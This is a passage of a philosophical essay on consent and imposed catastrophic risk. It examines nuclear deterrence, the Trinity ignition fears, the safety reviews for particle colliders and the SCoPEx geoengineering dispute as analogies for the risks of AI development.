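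A smaller war would also reach people who had no part in it. In one scenario India and Pakistan explode 500 weapons. If trade stops and farmers go on feeding grain to livestock, the food available in the second year falls by 91% in Russia and 72% in Britain, but by only about 20% in India and Pakistan, because cooling does more damage to farming at high latitudes. (These figures leave out the damage from the bombs themselves.)

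These models project mass death but not extinction. In the worst scenario, more than a billion people would still have enough to eat. Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most countries, although New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships in its ports, in place since the 1980s, would not keep out the soot. Extinction would require something further that the models do not cover, such as a collapse of society from which the survivors could not recover.

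Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* presents 5 billion deaths as a worst case. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year. They left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little light, which could save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. The biggest dispute is over the soot, because the team chose an amount for each scenario instead of simulating the fires. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a small war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at almost every step from the fires to the harvest, but gave no revised death toll.

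### The yearly chance of war

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, published one of the more explicit estimates in 2008. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 6% a year. He guessed that one in three such events would lead to such a crisis, that 10% to 50% of those crises would lead somebody to use a nuclear weapon, and that 10% to 50% of those uses would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these together gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance each year of a full-scale war starting this way.

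Only the first of those numbers is based on a count of events, and Hellman had to decide which events to include. The others are guesses about a kind of crisis of which there is perhaps one clear example, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at about one in a hundred.

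Another method is to ask many people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, that is roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The general public's figure was 10%, or about 0.5% a year.

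The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats disagreement between forecasters and experts as a rough sign of how uncertain a forecast is. A fivefold gap between two well-informed groups suggests that a forecast is very uncertain. The superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on questions that came up often enough to be scored, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

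The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly risk had been 1%, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would have been about 45%. At 0.1%, it would have been about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

A low yearly risk also adds up. Hellman and others have used 1% a year as a round figure for nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in 80 years is about 55% (1 − 0.99^80). At the experts' rate it is about 18%, and at the superforecasters' about 4%.

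This assumes that the yearly rate is known and constant. If it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of war within 80 years falls to about 43%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states act as if deterrence will succeed forever, although it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. That is right if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, but failure may take a very long time. The chance of war within 300 years is 95% at a yearly rate of 1%, but about 13% at the superforecasters' rate.

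The risk to an individual is high by the standards applied to other technologies. If a full-scale war would kill four people in five, Hellman's range gives the average person a yearly risk of death between one in 6,250 and one in 250, although in almost every year no one dies in a nuclear war. This risk is 16 to 400 times the higher of the thresholds Hansson reports, but the calculation multiplies one weak estimate by another.

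### Hostages and bystanders

The oldest moral objection to deterrence is that it holds civilians hostage. Paul Ramsey, an American theologian, imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had a baby tied to the front bumper. This would be a wicked way to make people drive carefully, even if every baby came home unharmed.

Michael Walzer answered in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the babies would have a terrible time, whereas people living under deterrence go about their lives and hardly notice it. This difference is real, but it can't be the whole answer, because in Smith's example of Russian roulette, A wrongs a victim who sleeps through everything. Walzer thought the threat to kill civilians was immoral, and defended it only as a necessity until someone found another way to prevent an attack.

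Philosophers then argued about whether a state may threaten to do something that would be wrong to do. Gregory Kavka claimed in 1978 that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, if forming it prevents disaster. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected this in 1987, arguing that if killing innocent people is wrong, so is being ready to kill them under certain conditions. They concluded that the Western powers should give up their deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

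The hostage objection fits Russians and Americans better than Kenyans. Threatening Moscow is supposed to influence the Russian government, but threatening Kenyan farmers with a failed harvest deters nobody. The farmers are bystanders, like the people who walked under New York's lighting wires, and their complaint is that two other countries are risking their lives.

Defenders of deterrence reply that giving it up would also be risky. A state that disarmed alone might invite attack or blackmail, and its allies might build bombs of their own. Even if every state disarmed, they would still know how to build the weapons, and in a crisis each side might race to rebuild them and use them first. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that the United States should disarm anyway. His main reason was that an attack on a country that could not retaliate would kill far fewer people than a war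 between two nuclear powers. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 1% chance of a war that kills 5 billion means 50 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of an attack that kills 100 million means 10 million. But most of the 10 million would be Americans, who might reasonably object to bearing that risk for everyone else's sake.

Every nuclear policy imposes risk on people who have not consented to it. If each person had a veto, a Kenyan could forbid the United States to keep its nuclear weapons and an American could forbid it to give them up. The same problem arose in Jacobson v. Massachusetts, where compulsory smallpox vaccination imposed a risk on Jacobson and exempting him would have imposed one on his neighbours.

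One could instead ask, as Frick does about vaccines, which policy gives each person better prospects. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's people. If deterrence prevents one war of that size every fifty years, it lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by about one in 1,700. That reduction falls within the range for the risk that deterrence creates, which is one in 6,250 to one in 250. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether deterrence has made the average person safer, and the trade-off is worse for people whose countries would probably have stayed out of the war it prevented. The nuclear powers cannot show a family in Kenya that deterrence improves its prospects, as a vaccination authority can with a vaccine.

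Some of the danger is easier to judge, because governments could reduce it while keeping their deterrents. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, experts estimated that structured reviews of how an accidental launch might happen would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and superforecasters estimated 10%. A government that skips such reviews is much like a lighting company that left worn insulation on its wires over a street.

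### Countries that have refused

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven in July 1996, and the president's casting vote broke the tie. The court held that threatening or using the weapons would generally violate the law of war, but that it could not decide whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought the weapons were unlawful in every case. The court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

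Nauru, a Pacific island state, had argued that neutrality protects a country from damage that crosses its border as well as from invading troops. The court agreed that the law of neutrality applies to nuclear war, but did not say what that law forbids. All fourteen judges found that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude the talks.

The Marshall Islands tried to enforce that duty. The United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958, and the country had never consented to the tests or the arsenals. In 2014 it brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, but the court could hear a case only if the state being sued consented. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to take part. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering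 their merits, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and another casting vote decided it.

The clearest refusal is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It bans members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires them to help people harmed by nuclear tests, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Kazakhstan, where more than 450 nuclear tests took place, chaired the members' meeting in March 2025, The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025) reports. The declaration from that meeting comes close to the consent argument by stating that nuclear weapons threaten the existence of every state, including those that firmly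 oppose deterrence, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025).

The treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)). Together they make up about half of the world's states. No nuclear power or NATO member has joined. Because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, the states that joined or signed have recorded their refusal without reducing the risk they face.

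The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives the nuclear powers their best claim to some kind of collective consent. Almost every state has joined it. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the other members promise not to build nuclear weapons. Their consent was conditional, because the five promised in return to negotiate disarmament, and the five have done little lately to keep that promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in over half a century (Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026)). In May the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time running, even though negotiators had already dropped a direct call for talks on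 a successor to New START.

In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

### Deterrence as a counterexample

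Nuclear deterrence exposes people to risk without their consent more clearly than cars or electricity do. But it is a poor example for showing that a consent requirement proves too much, because so many people reject deterrence, and a critic of AI can simply agree that the requirement would forbid it. About half the world's governments have joined or signed a treaty against it, and in 2017 Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons.

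No one has treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary innovation. Governments developed them in secret, and in 1947 Clement Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb without telling Parliament or most of the cabinet. No country lets a private company own one. British voters have had some say since then, and in 2016 the House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to renew the country's nuclear submarines. This is reasonable evidence of collective consent within Britain, but not elsewhere.

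The example still has some force against particular critics. Many people who object to AI companies gambling with humanity also support NATO's nuclear deterrent, and so accept that a few governments may endanger everyone else without asking. They usually accept this because they think disarming while rivals have nuclear weapons would be worse. If so, they reject the rule that nobody may impose a risk of death without consent, and think such a risk is permissible when refusing to take it would be more dangerous. People who argue that their own side must win the race to advanced AI say this condition applies to them.

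But this defence works better for keeping nuclear weapons in a world that already has them than for inventing them. Many of the scientists who began the work did so because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built one, and the Americans tested theirs in July.

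## The first atomic test and particle colliders

American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three years earlier, some of them had worried that such a bomb might set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth. Half a century later, people had similar fears about particle colliders. Nobody asked the public for permission in either case. The feared harm was as severe as any feared from AI, but most of the scientists involved thought it impossible or nearly so.

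### Nitrogen and the first bomb

According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb's heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might make neighbouring nuclei fuse, and so on through the whole atmosphere. The scientists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

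*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science writer Horgan, includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the bomb project. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer took the news to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem, found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and soon convinced Teller. By the time of the test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe was more worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail.

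Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculations in August 1946. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent for the radiation to keep it hot. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three men deliberately overstated the danger by assuming that every collision between nuclei caused fusion. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, but reaching the dangerous range would have required heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to about a hundred billion degrees, which would take roughly a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

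The report nevertheless ends with the caveat that the scientists could not exclude some more complicated way for the reaction to spread. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's call for further research when it released GPT-4. He writes as if the scientists had gone ahead with Trinity despite the caveat, but they wrote it a year after the test.

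His point may still be partly right. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that, in Buck's account, Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. The calculations supposedly gave a figure slightly below that. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

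The figure is poorly sourced. The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report gives no probability and no way to derive one. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure of three in a million in a 1975 article. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". These explanations don't fit together well, but the figure is worthless as an estimate under either one.

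Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never publicly corrected her. If so, it shows how much risk Compton was willing to take, not how much risk there was. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

Bethe sounded more certain as the years passed. Soon after the war, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1976 he was calling it impossible. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that the oceans could burn only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in them. Trinity therefore posed no real danger of ignition, but the scientists had weaker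 grounds for saying so in 1945.

### Strangelets and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek had publicly called one disaster scenario "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about safety then multiplied in the media. Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

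Wilczek's scenario involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, and strange matter would also contain a third. Some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, would attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and grow until it consumed the Earth.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, set out four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm. The most stable form would have to be negatively charged, since a positive lump would repel nuclei, and a collision would have to produce such a lump. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely, and theory suggested that RHIC would make fewer strangelets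 than weaker machines already in use.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was black holes. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC's collisions are far too weak to create one. Some theories with extra dimensions of space allow microscopic black holes, but physicists expect them to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Nobody has directly observed this radiation, so critics asked what would happen if a black hole survived and began to swallow the Earth.

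The main empirical argument for safety is that the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Each of the collider's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth had survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues based the argument on the Moon's survival, because the Moon has no atmosphere to shield its surface from heavy cosmic-ray nuclei.

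The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, because two beams that meet head-on can leave a new particle almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray that hits the Earth produces fast debris that might pass through the planet. Ellis and colleagues answered that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and uncharged ones would stop inside much denser stars, which still exist. For strangelets, a panel at CERN led by Alvaro de Rújula considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which can leave slow debris. Dangerous strangelets produced this way would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, but astronomers see too few such explosions for this to be happening.

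The Brookhaven reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, admitted that odd enough assumptions could defeat the cosmic-ray arguments. For example, a strangelet might live long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it reached a star. The reviewers therefore relied mainly on theory, and added that such assumptions don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

### Kent's count of expected deaths

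Kent did not dispute the theory. He asked whether the cosmic-ray limits were reassuring on their own, as both teams had first claimed.

De Rújula's panel put the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life below one in 50 million. For any one person, that is comparable to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. For the world's population, then about six billion, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven team's most cautious limit, one in 100,000, allows 60,000. In their first version, they calculated a limit of about one in 10,000, which allows 600,000, and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent objected.

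These numbers are upper limits. The Moon's survival is compatible with a risk of one in 100,000 and also with no risk at all, and Kent says that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. But he argues that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would be willing to go ahead with a risk exactly that large. He thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent replies that, in standard risk analysis, a small chance of killing billions is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. (By comparison with British rules on nuclear waste, he suggests a limit well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.)

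Kent also considers the objection that such caution would make progress impossible, which resembles the charge that requiring consent proves too much. He replies that more theoretical work and some tentative experiments could almost certainly have greatly tightened the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. His demand is easier to defend than an individual veto because a laboratory can meet it by doing more research, while no amount of research would guarantee the consent of eight billion people.

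### The chance that the argument is wrong

Whether the theory deserves so much trust is a separate question, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a way to approach it. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

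P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is mistaken.

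Serious mistakes are common enough to make these numbers plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the Trinity bomb, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

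The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw too. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but RHIC had already been running for five years. De Rújula's panel also needed about 30 steps to reach its result. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the panel calculated.

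For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case is only one in 10,000, staying within that limit requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

That last probability is the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A flaw in a safety argument does not create a danger, as Jaffe and colleagues had already noted about the cosmic-ray limits. Even if the argument is flawed, a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four unlikely things were true, so a figure well below 0.15% seems defensible. But the method shows why an extremely small probability is not reassuring by itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the 2008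 CERN review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that as an overall estimate.

Ord and colleagues also answer the worry that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. For colliders, they recommend several independent arguments, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. The safety argument about black holes already partly follows this approach. Even if black holes do not evaporate, they should carry a charge that would make those produced by cosmic rays stop in the Earth. If they can lose that charge, the survival of dense stars still limits the danger.

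### An argument in place of consent

Hardly anyone thinks that CERN wronged humanity by switching on the LHC. Yet the feared disaster would have killed everyone, and some people did object. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider, and the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. If any chance of extinction required everyone's consent, those two men could have kept the LHC switched off. So most people do not think severity alone makes consent necessary, and Samuel's suggestion that extinction sets AI apart also needs a condition about probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) supplies one when it answers the worry that caring about tiny risks would prohibit almost everything by arguing that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

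One explanation for the collider verdict is that people had no risk to consent to, because if the physics is right, CERN could not have created a black hole that would swallow them. But people did bear the small risk that the physicists were wrong, and for that risk the safety argument worked more like hypothetical consent. Hansson doubts that such consent can settle anything when reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. This problem nearly disappears when the probability is low enough, because even a very cautious person accepts some tiny chance of global catastrophe whenever she crosses a street.

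The argument can serve this purpose only if people outside the project can check it. They could not check it at Trinity, because the calculations were secret and the men who made them were building the bomb. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman told Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he had no published analysis to consult.

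The collider reviews were public, which is how Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found mistakes in them. But the reviews were not fully independent, since four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommends having a second group play devil's advocate. He also believes the US government approved RHIC partly based on the first version of its safety review, and he knows of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the reviewers revised it.

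A public vote would have been a poor way to find out whether strangelets exist, but physics could not settle how much risk was worth taking to understand matter better. Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. The public or its representatives should have made that decision, but the scientists and their funders largely made it for them.

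## Geoengineering and gene research

The public had no say in the Trinity test and almost none in the particle colliders. But residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, claimed a say in 1976, when Harvard biologists wanted to combine genes from different species, and the Saami people of northern Europe did the same in 2021, when Harvard scientists wanted to study ways of dimming the sun. In both cases people feared harm that could spread across the world. The biologists had permission within about seven months, but the climate scientists never flew their experiment.

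### One atmosphere for everyone

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. Häggström calls it perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, because either could affect almost everyone on Earth.

The most studied way of reflecting sunlight is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft or balloons would release fine particles or droplets about 20 km up, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. No rain falls at that height to wash the particles out, so they stay up far longer than smoke near the ground, and winds carry them around the globe. Somebody would have to keep replacing them for as long as the greenhouse gases remained, possibly for centuries. If the releases stopped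 suddenly, the warming they had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

The particles could also shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer, and some regions would probably do worse than others. A country that refused to take part would get the altered weather anyway.

### Whether it needs the world's consent

In 2009 the philosopher David Morrow and the climate scientists Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed ethical rules for geoengineering research, based on those for medical experiments. They wanted researchers to obtain the global public's consent before starting, to seek a fair balance of risks and benefits, and to make each experiment no longer or larger than necessary.

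Four years later, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer acknowledged a problem with the medical model. One patient can decline to join an antidepressant trial while others take part, but a large climate experiment involves everybody, so it could never take place if it needed each person's informed consent. Governments rarely need unanimity to raise taxes or protect a species, and Morrow and colleagues concluded that a collective decision needs a legitimate decision-maker instead. They quote the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that consent is "ill-suited to the political world".

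Morrow and colleagues take their test of legitimacy from Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. A global institution passes if it has the continuing consent of democratic states, avoids serious injustice, keeps to its stated mission, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and lets outsiders see what it is doing and penalise it for failing. Morrow and colleagues add that the larger undemocratic states would have to agree too, since so many people live in them. They propose this test only for experiments, and think deployment might need a stricter one.

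No such institution exists. Even if one did, a government could agree to an experiment over the objections of a minority within its borders. Morrow and colleagues recognise that the people most vulnerable to these experiments may not be well represented by governments or campaign groups, and want the institution to engage them directly. A minority could then voice its objections but would still be subject to the decision.

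Hansson, who holds that informed consent requires a veto, also has an objection to using it outside medicine that would apply even if everybody could be asked. In medicine, a doctor proposes a treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it. If an engineering project copies that procedure, the public can judge a finished proposal but has no part in working out the alternatives. Hansson thinks this is the most important reason not to use the medical idea in other fields.

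In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong tries to keep a place for consent by distinguishing its forms. He agrees that explicit consent from everyone affected is practically impossible, especially since many of them have not been born, and then considers two substitutes.

Implied consent infers agreement from the risks people already accept. For example, people who tolerate cars would in effect have agreed to any technology that is no more dangerous. Wong replies that this needs an objective measure of risk, which is unavailable for geoengineering because nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people apply the same values in every part of life, and it lets experts infer people's consent from figures without consulting them.

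The other substitute is hypothetical consent. Wong asks why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone. If the answer is that the imagined procedure is fair, then its fairness justifies the obligation and the consent is redundant. He also doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life would all accept one imagined procedure.

Wong's main claim is that the form of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Those who think everyone affected should take part directly in decisions tend to require explicit consent, while those who trust elected representatives may settle for hypothetical consent to the institution that decides. Wong describes two ways to choose a form of consent but endorses neither, so he doesn't replace the veto with any single rule. The "theory-driven" approach is to defend an account of democracy and derive the form of consent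 from it. The "contextual" approach is to choose a form that suits the particular technology and the political beliefs of the people whose consent is needed.

Neither of Wong's approaches can replace the veto. The theory-driven approach needs agreement about the best political order, which Wong admits is unlikely across the world. The contextual approach looks more promising for a local project. Wong cites the philosopher Kyle Whyte's view that early research that threatens indigenous peoples' way of life should follow a consent process built on their customary law. But an aerosol programme affects people with every kind of political belief, so under this approach a single decision would call for different forms of consent. Wong does show that a critic can't infer "nobody has consented" directly from "nobody can opt out", because that inference assumes that only explicit consent counts.

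### Harvard's balloon

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a project by Harvard scientists Frank Keutsch and David Keith. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a balloon would carry instruments and propellers into the stratosphere and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The scientists would then compare the particles' spread with their computer simulations.

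Morrow and colleagues would not have required global consent for SCoPEx. Their rules cover experiments large enough to change the climate measurably, which could take hundreds of kilotons of particles a year. Even 100 kilotons is about 50 million times the most it would have released.

The first flight, planned for June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have released nothing. The Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* describes it as a test of steering, power, navigation and communications. The flight could go ahead only if an advisory committee that Harvard had set up for the project recommended it.

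Esrange lies in the Saami homeland, which stretches from Norway to Russia's Kola peninsula. On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups asked the committee to cancel the flight. They complained in their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (Saami Council, 2021), that Harvard had made an agreement with the space corporation before talking to the Saami or, as far as they knew, to the Swedish government. Harvard had appointed a committee of almost entirely US citizens or residents, with no member from Sweden. This is close to Hansson's complaint about finished proposals. But the signatories wanted more than a better procedure. They said nobody should develop the technology without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

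The research team had already objected to part of this burden, arguing that no single project should have to settle whether using the technology would be ethical, who should decide, or whether research would lead to deployment. The team said that no other field had faced such a requirement and that research would have to stop under it. This objection is a smaller version of the charge of proving too much. The signatories answered that the dangers were extraordinary, including damage to food and water supplies for billions of people and the need to manage the technology without interruption for hundreds of years.

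Those dangers come from deployment, and a balloon carrying no particles poses none of them. The signatories linked the flight to these dangers by treating it as part of a programme meant to make deployment possible. Research does sometimes gather momentum, but so would computer modelling, and requiring global consensus before anyone runs a climate model is much harder to defend.

The space corporation called off the flight on 31 March. It is state-owned, which may be why SRM360 says the Swedish government cancelled the experiment. AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes the corporation as saying scientists were divided over geoengineering. The advisory committee recommended consulting Swedish society before doing any SCoPEx research in Sweden, and expected a delay until 2022. According to The Harvard Crimson, the committee planned a "listening-based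 engagement activity" to learn what Swedes and indigenous people thought.

In June the Saami Council went further and asked Harvard to end all its work on solar geoengineering, wherever it took place. Thirty-five indigenous groups co-signed the request (Risse 2023, *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*). Risse, a Harvard philosopher, thinks universities should give indigenous views a strong voice, partly because nobody can consult future generations and these groups' attitude to nature is the best available substitute. He still supports the research, and thinks Harvard should have replied that it respectfully disagreed and then tested somewhere else. The Council might reasonably have doubted that being heard made any difference, but anyone who argues a case and loses could have the same doubt.

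The team suspended the project in August 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it, according to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, says the team did not carry out field tests because environmentalists and indigenous residents opposed them. Keutsch, quoted in Scientific American, said that the field had changed and that it was time to pursue other kinds of research. Keith told The Harvard Crimson that the experiment had been "blown out of proportion". Opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight and probably helped to end the project, but solar geoengineering research continued at Harvard.

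### Outdoor tests after SCoPEx

Experimenters who did not seek permission got further than those who did. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The Mexican government learned of it afterwards and announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. If an oversight committee mainly gives opponents somewhere to send their objections, researchers have a reason not to set one up. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, several of whom had served on the SCoPEx committee, argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) for standard rules set in advance, which would at least apply to everyone.

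In 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had not told the city council beforehand. Consultants hired by the city found no significant danger to health, but the council still voted unanimously to end the experiment.

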